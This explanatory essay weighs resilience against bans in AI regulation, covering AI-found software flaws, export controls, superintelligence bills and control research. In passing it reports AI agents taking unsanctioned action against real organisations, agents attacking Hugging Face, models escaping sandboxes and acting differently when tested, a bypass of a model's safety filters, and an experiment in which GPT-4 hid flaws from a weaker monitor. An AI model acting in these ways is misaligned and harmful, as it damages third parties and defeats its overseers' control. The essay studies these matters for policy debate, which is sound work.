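# Regulating AI through resilience and diversity, or prohibiting dangerous approaches

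## The two approaches and the terms of the dispute

Governments can respond to the risk of harm from artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can try to stop anyone from building or releasing dangerous systems, through bans, strict conditions on design or limits on who may obtain them. Or they can permit many kinds of AI and strengthen society's ability to withstand the harm that some of them do, an approach usually called resilience. Some of its supporters add that diversity among AI systems also offers protection, because other systems may not share a flaw found in one. The disagreement predates today's AI, and regulators have had much the same argument over nanotechnology and gene editing.

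### One risk, two responses

Software security shows the difference between the two approaches, because companies and governments have recently tried versions of both. Most software contains flaws, and some let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding such a flaw and writing the code that takes advantage of it, known as an exploit, used to require rare expertise. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that did both largely by itself. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In the core of Linux, which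 runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

A government that takes the restrictive path would keep such a model out of circulation. The United States came close in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions: Fable 5, for the public, with filters that block dangerous requests about hacking, and Mythos 5, with fewer filters, for a small group of security partners. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed the filters and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws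 and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The company maintains that the bypass was minor because every model it tested, including weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. It had an obvious interest in saying so, though it also reports that government testers judged both the old and new filters extraordinarily strong. The order had shut out everyone, including defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security and technology industries.

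The other approach keeps the model in use and fixes the software it could attack. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing alongside Mythos Preview, giving about 50 organisations, among them Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable. In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company counted more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Repair went more slowly. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 such flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, and 75 had been patched. This was partly because the customary 90-day period for fixing a flaw before publication had barely begun, but some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

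Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the shortage of patches odd and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders need to check its account. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better at this work than other models. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, reviewed the public evidence and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on many benchmarks. If that is right, an order against one company's model covers only part of the risk, and software needs to be hardened against several models.

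Glasswing combined the two approaches, since Anthropic used a model to harden software but refused to sell that model to the general public. In October 2026 the company expanded a programme that gives security professionals one of three levels of access to its models' hacking capabilities.

### The systems and the harms at issue

Mythos and GPT-5.5 were frontier models when they appeared, meaning they were among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or reads X-rays. As more capable systems appear, a law that refers to "frontier models" covers different systems from one year to the next.

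Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 at short notice because customers reach it through servers that the company or its cloud partners run. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model this way, because its developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and alter. The developer cannot recall the copies or stop users from removing the safeguards.

That is one reason open weights matter so much to nonproliferation, the policy of limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Licences, export controls and restrictions on open weights are all nonproliferation measures, as was the June order. A prohibition, or ban, goes further by forbidding anyone to build, release or use a kind of AI, whatever precautions the developer takes.

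The harms also differ in kind. In misuse, a person uses AI to do deliberate damage. An accident is unintended harm, for instance when a system makes an error that its operators fail to catch. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks slightly differently, into malicious use, malfunctions (which include unreliability and loss of control) and systemic risks such as the effect on jobs.

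Real events can fit more than one of these categories. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. It had given AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on their own, access to the open internet and had disabled some of their safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nobody at the institute wanted this, so on its side it was an accident rather than misuse, while the agents' conduct looks like misalignment. The distinction matters in practice because vetting customers may keep a model away from criminals, but it does little about a model that misbehaves when a careful and well-meaning person uses it.

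The most sweeping proposals target superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers doubt that the concept is coherent, while others want superintelligence outlawed before it is built. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed such a ban in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Axios covered in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

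As of December 2026, the strongest models on the market come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI released its Astra model in September, and Anthropic followed in November with Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding software flaws and broke out of its sandbox, an isolated test environment, less often in controlled tests. The best open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi series, and trail the frontier by months. On hacking tasks, AISI measured a narrower gap in 2026 than the six to ten months it had found in 2025, but it warned that the narrower gap does not predict whether open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*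 reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI agents can complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

### Four ways of governing a new technology

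In *Resilience*, the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) sort bans, resilience and other tools by whether they act before or after harm occurs and whether they let a technology go ahead by default or hold it back. For each of the four resulting categories, they give an example of a technology for which they think that tool should be the main one.

| | Permissive | Prohibitive |
|---|---|---|
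| Before harm | Risk analysis (a new chemical) | Precaution (genetic modification of a flu virus) |
| After harm | Resilience (artificial intelligence) | Liability (a crash of a self-driving car) |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from the available evidence and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It works adequately for ordinary chemicals, which laboratories can test. When data are sparse, the result depends on the analyst's assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans that differed 1,600-fold despite being based on the same experimental evidence.

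Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer and restricts a technology until someone has shown it to be safe. Marchant and Stevens object that it tends to ignore what people lose by going without the technology, and that its advocates rarely specify how much uncertainty should trigger restrictions or what evidence would lift them. A ban is the strictest form of precaution. Marchant and Stevens mention campaign groups that read the precautionary principle as requiring bans or moratoria on new technologies, and consider that reading extreme because a banned technology never gets the chance to be shown to be safe. They have more sympathy for a version that lets development proceed cautiously, step by step.

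Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it. This compensates victims and gives companies a reason to take care, without requiring anyone to predict dangers. But a victim must prove what caused the injury, which can be nearly impossible with a new technology, and a small firm may be unable to pay.

Resilience limits the damage when something goes wrong and speeds recovery. Marchant and Stevens give the example of a storm that hits an electricity network, where resilience can be measured by how few homes lose power and how quickly the company restores it. Measures such as monitoring, redundant systems and "kill switches" have to be in place before the emergency, although they take effect only once it has begun. Patching software before an attack does not fit their account neatly, because a good patch prevents the harm altogether. In the debate over AI, "resilience" has a wider sense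 that includes patching, namely the capacity to withstand harm as well as to adapt and recover.

They put AI in the resilience category because they judged in 2017 that the danger of superintelligence was too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They recommended watching for early signs of trouble and building in ways to shut systems down. But they also held that the case for acting beforehand becomes much stronger where the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They treat the flu virus differently for this reason, since a modified strain that escaped from a laboratory could cause a catastrophe that no later measure would undo. Much of the present dispute is about whether advanced AI still belongs in the resilience category or now belongs with the virus.

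Their division between acting before and after harm also explains why the timing of regulation is so contentious. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

### Three separate questions

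People who argue about banning AI often conflate three questions. The first is whether a ban is needed, which depends on how bad and how likely the worst outcomes are, and whether milder measures would prevent them. The second is whether governments could enforce a ban, which depends on whether they could detect violations, secure cooperation from other countries, and deal with model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The third is whether permitting many kinds of AI would make the world safer. That depends largely on whether different systems fail at different times and for different reasons, or whether each additional system mostly adds another chance of disaster.

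Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Someone may think that the world would be better off without models that write exploits, but that no government can get rid of them. It would not follow that a variety of such models is safe, since there may be no good option. A ban that governments could enforce might still be pointless if maintainers patched their software faster than attackers could exploit it. Variety could also protect against one kind of harm but not another. If hospitals run different systems, a single flaw is less likely to disable them all, but that does not help against a person who needs only one capable model to do great damage.

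Many people hold mixed positions for this reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet asks for legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and set speed limits so that AI does not entirely take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it was the target of a government order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. It warned that the standard behind the order would halt nearly every new model if regulators applied it across the industry.

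*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is much closer to prohibition. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause is meant to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. But if the talks fail and China seems determined to race ahead regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it can without losing.

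## Bans and purity requirements, and the argument for them

Lawmakers have so far tried three ways of defining what a law against dangerous AI forbids: by how the AI is used, how capable it is, or how it is built. The choice determines how much of today's technology the law covers and how easy it is to tell whether a developer has broken it.

### What a ban can forbid

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans particular uses of AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has made it illegal to sell or use AI that is likely to cause people significant harm by manipulating them or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. Nobody may build a face-recognition database by scraping photographs indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. Police may not use AI to predict, from a personality profile alone, that a person will commit a crime. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of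 up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of these bans depend on the setting. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may not run live face recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim. Each ban rules out one application and leaves the technology available for others, so society gives up little. But these bans offer little protection against a model like Mythos Preview, which is dangerous in the hands of anyone who wants to break into computers. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU relies on other articles, which require developers to assess and reduce serious risks but do not ban the models.

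A ban on a capability applies to the model itself. The usual target is superintelligence, which bills in both the United States and Britain would outlaw, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Their drafters have to describe a machine that does not yet exist. A law can ban such a thing, contrary to a literal reading of the subtitle of Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, "You can't ban something that doesn't exist". Britain made it a crime in 2001 to place a cloned human embryo in a woman's womb, although nobody had cloned a person. But that law named an act that any doctor would recognise, and no such act marks when an AI system becomes superintelligent. A developer might find out only by testing the finished system.

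Some lawmakers would ban recursive self-improvement, the most likely route to superintelligence, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs something better still, perhaps faster than people can follow. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes one such bill that Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning in September. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The same agency would license the training and release of frontier models, and employees who disabled a kill switch or containment system would face criminal penalties.

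Bans also differ in duration. Khanna's would end when its conditions were met, whereas Sanders wants superintelligence outlawed permanently. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, has proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The most widely endorsed text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published in October 2025. Its signatories want the development of superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 800 prominent figures signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the former British defence secretary Des Browne, who defends the idea in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*.

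### Purity requirements

A purity requirement allows only AI that meets one strict standard and bans every other design, however good the evidence for its safety. Most safety regulation is less restrictive. For example, a drug company must show that its medicine works and is reasonably safe, but regulators do not require a particular class of molecule. Two research programmes suggest what the standard for AI might be. Both began as proposals for building safer systems, and they would become purity requirements only if a government accepted nothing else.

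In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers to prove that a system is safe before they switch it on. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right. For an AI that manages an electricity network, the world model would describe how the network responds to changes in supply and demand. The specification might require that the chance of a blackout stay below some figure, and the operator would not connect the AI without a proof that it met this requirement.

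The difficulty grows as systems become more general. Engineers understand electricity networks well, but a world model for an assistant that writes code, gives advice and browses the internet would also have to cover human behaviour. The proof depends on the accuracy of that model, so a system could be proved safe and still be dangerous if the model leaves out, for example, the possibility that the assistant talks an operator into ignoring an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for weaker guarantees, such as bounds on probabilities, and expect AI to help with the modelling. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) took a more exclusive position in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*.

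Bengio and colleagues (2025) would restrict the kind of AI that can be built. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but has no goals. One component generates theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions and estimates how uncertain each answer is. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, or as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Because the system has no goals to pursue, it should have no reason to deceive its users or resist shutdown.

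Someone could turn a non-agentic model into an agent. A user could ask which action would be most likely to bring about some result, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same automatically. A law that required non-agentic AI would therefore also have to regulate the software around the model, which the model's developer may not control.

None of the leading models of 2026 would satisfy either standard. No one has proved them safe, and companies sell them largely because they act as agents. A government that imposed either requirement today would in effect ban frontier AI until the research succeeded. Some supporters of restraint find this acceptable. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, better diagnoses and faster scientific discovery do not depend on building a system that can outthink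 humanity.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has raised a problem for any ban that ends when safety has been shown. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary of his objection to the 2025 statement, he asks how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Ball thinks governments would end up creating an official institution to build it, which he calls the worst possible way to go about it. Proof before building is meant to solve this problem, since a mathematical proof does not require a trial run. But somebody still has to check the world model behind the proof against reality, and much of the relevant evidence may be missing for a system unlike any before it, so Ball's objection applies in part to proofs as well.

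### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

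The pause would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

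The bill also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Schlangen points out that it outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six such traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also mentions helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying one's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one such trait, including a model that a company used only internally.

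Even the main definition may cover models already on sale, because "match" is a lower bar than the usual idea of superintelligence. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described the target more narrowly, as AI that people can no longer control or turn off. On the day the sponsors announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. That term usually means AI that roughly equals human abilities in all domains. If Brockman was right, Astra would meet the "match" test, though it could still be turned off. The summary also doesn't specify which humans AI should be compared with, or how many domains count as a broad range. A model that beats specialists at programming but makes elementary mistakes in running a project would therefore meet the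 definition only on some readings.

The precursor traits remove much of this doubt, because today's models plainly have some of them. Schlangen quotes the sponsors' press release, which says that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that account, the bill would make the leading companies' existing products illegal. Schlangen adds that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The deception trait could be even broader, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked.

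The best reply is that the sponsors intend the bill to cover these models. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Casar described existing models as already "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled". A threshold that only superintelligence meets might apply too late, so a law intended to prevent superintelligence has to restrict the abilities that lead up to it. The bill also appears to let existing systems become legal again, because the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI, and has spoken warmly of possible medical breakthroughs.

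This reply answers the charge of careless drafting, but it makes the bill harder to defend on its merits. The companies in Project Glasswing repaired their software with a model that had one of the forbidden traits, and they could not have done the same work with a model without it. Removing a capability is also harder than blocking it. A filter stops a model from answering certain requests but leaves the ability in its weights. The ability to find flaws in software is hard to remove because it draws on much the same knowledge as writing software well. Sanders and Casar could narrow the clause by setting measurable thresholds and exempting supervised defensive work. As described, it amounts to a ban on the most advanced current models, which its supporters need to justify.

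Several people inside the industry support the bill. An Associated Press story published by Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), quoted a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considered an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present course. A researcher in OpenAI's safety division also backed the bill. The Associated Press considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, a sympathetic campaign group, declined to endorse it and asked for a more measured approach.

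In November Casar called for a narrower ban. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar suggested that the new Congress prioritise a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which might attract Republican votes. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also judged the threat from automated AI research urgent enough for Congress to act, in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

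Asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill. But Reason notes that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Which companies a ban covers would depend on its wording. Khanna's version, as Stan describes it, concerns models that improve themselves, so a company whose engineers directed every step might stay within the law. A ban on AI that can "greatly accelerate" research would cover the same company, because the engineers' presence would not change what the model can do. The narrower bill would spare many ordinary uses of AI, but its drafters would still have to decide how much help from AI to allow.

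### The argument from irreversibility

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known general statement of the underlying worry. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but it cannot put a ball back. Bostrom argues that if nuclear weapons had needed no rare materials, and anyone could have made one by passing an electric current through metal between sheets of glass, some people would have done it and cities could not have survived.

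Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity first leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require global cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would welcome destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody is entitled to be confident that it is false.

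Bostrom's example of easily made nuclear weapons corresponds to the misuse of AI. He also considers technologies with hidden dangers that people could unleash by accident, which would include a misaligned superintelligence. The paper gives bans only limited support. Bostrom doubts that the world could halt technological development in general, favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, and devotes much of the discussion to policing and global governance. A ban on one technology helps only if people can recognise that it would be catastrophic before they develop it.

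Advocates of a ban on superintelligence believe that they can. The fullest statement of their case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, makes a shorter one for a general audience. Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some harms are irreversible, above all human extinction and the permanent loss of control over AI.
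2. A single failure involving a superintelligent system could cause such a harm.
3. Nobody can test defences against such a system in advance, because every opponent available for the test is weaker.
4. Therefore nobody should build one.

The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that failure is likely enough to outweigh what people would gain from success. Much of the disagreement is about this assumption.

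### Whether one failure would be enough

People dispute whether one bad AI system could cause irreversible harm such as extinction. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) describes superintelligent AIs as fully autonomous and able to overpower any country's national security institutions. Browne's essay for RUSI contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which cannot improve or copy themselves or resist being shut down.

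If superintelligence means a system that can defeat every institution on Earth, the premise is true by definition. The argument then depends on whether a real system would reach that position before anyone could respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it would. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades. Factory owners took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Caution slows adoption further where errors could do serious harm. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep control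 throughout, with much human work consisting of supervising AI.

This is a good argument against expecting sudden economic upheaval. It is weaker against a system that gains access nobody meant to give it, since such a system does not depend on customers changing how they work. The evidence so far supports neither side very strongly. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the damage was limited, as even ControlAI's campaigners acknowledge. One failure was clearly not enough to cause lasting harm on that occasion. But the agents were not superintelligent, so the incident provides little evidence about what a superintelligent system would do.

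### Testing against a stronger opponent

Engineers normally learn from failure, for example by crashing cars into walls and revising the design. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method stops working once an AI can kill its makers. Techniques that worked on weaker systems would then have to work on a stronger one at the first attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach after launch.

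The way developers make AI adds to the difficulty. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model's aims are. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) concludes that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability or goal but cannot show that it has none. Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them and behave differently. Harm can also occur during testing, because testers have to run the model and, at some point, give it access to a computer. Some of the agents in the July attack were undergoing evaluation and many others were still in training, so checking models before release would have come too late.

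The premise is still too strong as stated. Developers can test defences against models as capable as any attacker's, as Project Glasswing did for software. They can also test whether weak overseers can contain a stronger model. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write computer programs and try to slip hidden flaws into some of them. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, screened the results with the help of a limited number of checks by trusted humans. Some of the procedures they tried did much better than simple monitoring. Developers can learn from such experiments how well defences work against a model somewhat stronger than its overseers, provided they can get it to attack as hard as it can.

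Those results may not carry over to a far stronger system. If abilities grow in small steps, each generation can help test the next, and developers may see their defences weakening before they fail. A large jump would remove that warning. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the existing trend in hacking ability, so jumps of some size do occur. The premise therefore holds best for rapid self-improvement, which gives prohibitionists a reason to seek a ban on that first.

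### Whether the danger is speculative

Several critics dispute the assumption that catastrophe is likely enough to matter. *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that proposals to ban superintelligence rest on speculation, and favors incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. Amodei (2026), who takes the risks seriously, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

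Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of this objection. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is above zero, and that further research could tell us. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers give a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, where better measurements will show whether it is on course to hit. The risk of nuclear war is different, because the weapons exist and the uncertainty is about what people will do with them. When a risk is speculative, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce the uncertainty first. They also warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

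Narayanan and Kapoor expect misalignment to appear early, because a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. Deception is harder to detect this way, since a deceptive system might behave well in small jobs to be given larger ones. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release.

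Prohibitionists answer that the first conclusive evidence of the danger may be the catastrophe itself. Astronomers can measure an asteroid without changing its path, but companies keep building more capable AI while researchers study the risk. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Browne places the burden of proof on those who would build superintelligence, citing the Trinity test of 1945. Before that test, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found it extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argues that leading scientists have no comparable result for superintelligence and say that no means of controlling it is in sight. Even a reassuring calculation could be wrong. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb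 to yield about six megatons, and it yielded fifteen.

Supporters of a ban can also argue that if developers cannot specify a model's preferences, they have no particular reason to expect a much more capable model to have the preferences they intended. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its researchers' view that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would be an "unprecedented catastrophe". But the argument about preferences is only a reason to expect some misalignment. An argument for extinction needs further steps, because a system can have odd preferences without the ability or any reason to act on them at humanity's expense.

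The events of 2026 have shifted this debate somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor located AI's risks mainly in deployment rather than development, which is hard to reconcile with agents breaking into outside systems during training and testing. Capable models are now known to sometimes act against their developers' wishes in consequential ways. It is still speculative, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense of the word, whether such conduct could end in an irreversible catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio's warnings deserve weight as expert judgement, but they are not a substitute for measuring the risk, which nobody has been able to do.

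### From danger to prohibition

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the kind of ban. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would bring a benefit of B, that a catastrophe would do harm of L, and that building a superintelligence now would lead to catastrophe with probability p. Building it is then better than a permanent ban only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means p must be less than B/(B + L). If catastrophe is 99 times as bad as success is good, the threshold is 1%. If L is infinite, a ban is better at any probability above zero, but the same reasoning would forbid every invention that could conceivably lead to extinction.

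Delay is easier to justify. Suppose that waiting a year loses benefits worth c and lowers the probability of catastrophe by d. Waiting is worthwhile if d(B + L) is greater than c. With the same figures, a year's delay that loses 2% of B is worthwhile if research during that year cuts the risk by just over 0.02 percentage points. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who doubts the gloomiest forecasts might still support a moratorium. The argument fails if the true risk is zero, because d is then also zero and the delay only loses benefits. It also fails if d is negative, which could happen if only the most careful developers stop.

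Miotti argues that this last problem calls for an international ban, because even if one scientist found a way to control superintelligence, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the fear that a ban would give governments too much power. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, they write that governments already prohibit dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons.

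Irreversibility supports the 2025 statement better than it supports the bill. Because nobody can undo an extinction and lawmakers can lift a ban when the evidence improves, it makes sense to wait as long as waiting teaches us something. To justify a permanent ban, Sanders and Casar must also claim that no amount of research will ever make superintelligence safe enough, or else trust a later Congress to repeal the law if it does.

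## Whether bans can be enforced, and what they cost

Waiting for better evidence works only if developers wait. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, doubt that governments could make them wait, and think that trying would leave people less safe. They set out this argument in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and extended it in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue against nonproliferation, but a ban on building some kind of AI would need much the same enforcement.

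### The case against nonproliferation

The argument has five premises:

1. Many people know how to build capable models, and many organisations publish their code, data and training methods.
2. Rivals match the best models within months, and anyone can download some of the results.
3. Training keeps getting cheaper, so a government that wants to preserve a restriction has to watch more people and forbid more things every year.
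4. Restriction leaves the market to a few companies, so many products come to depend on the same model and share its flaws.
5. A society that relies on a single barrier is unprepared when it gives way, for example because someone steals a model's weights or an adversary learns to train its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest in resilience instead of trying to keep dangerous AI abilities scarce. They expect that a government determined to do the latter would restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and end up licensing every release. They challenge supporters of such measures to say where they would stop, and whether they would, for instance, limit the movement of researchers between countries. Governments built the nuclear regime once, but they might have to keep adding restrictions on digital technologies, because AI will not be the last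 one with both peaceful and harmful uses.

The 2026 essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor give three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of anticipated harm rather than harm that has occurred. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the makers of a tool that criminals might misuse. And it bypasses the normal government process, for example through an emergency declaration. These are matters of degree, and an intervention with more of these marks needs a stronger justification.

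The June 2026 order against Fable 5 had all three features to some extent, since it was based on anticipated harm, restricted Anthropic and its customers rather than hackers, and came from the executive branch. Sanders and Casar's bill has only the first two, because Congress would have to pass it. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept some restrictions. They consider American export controls on chips a modest measure and think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

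### How far open models trail

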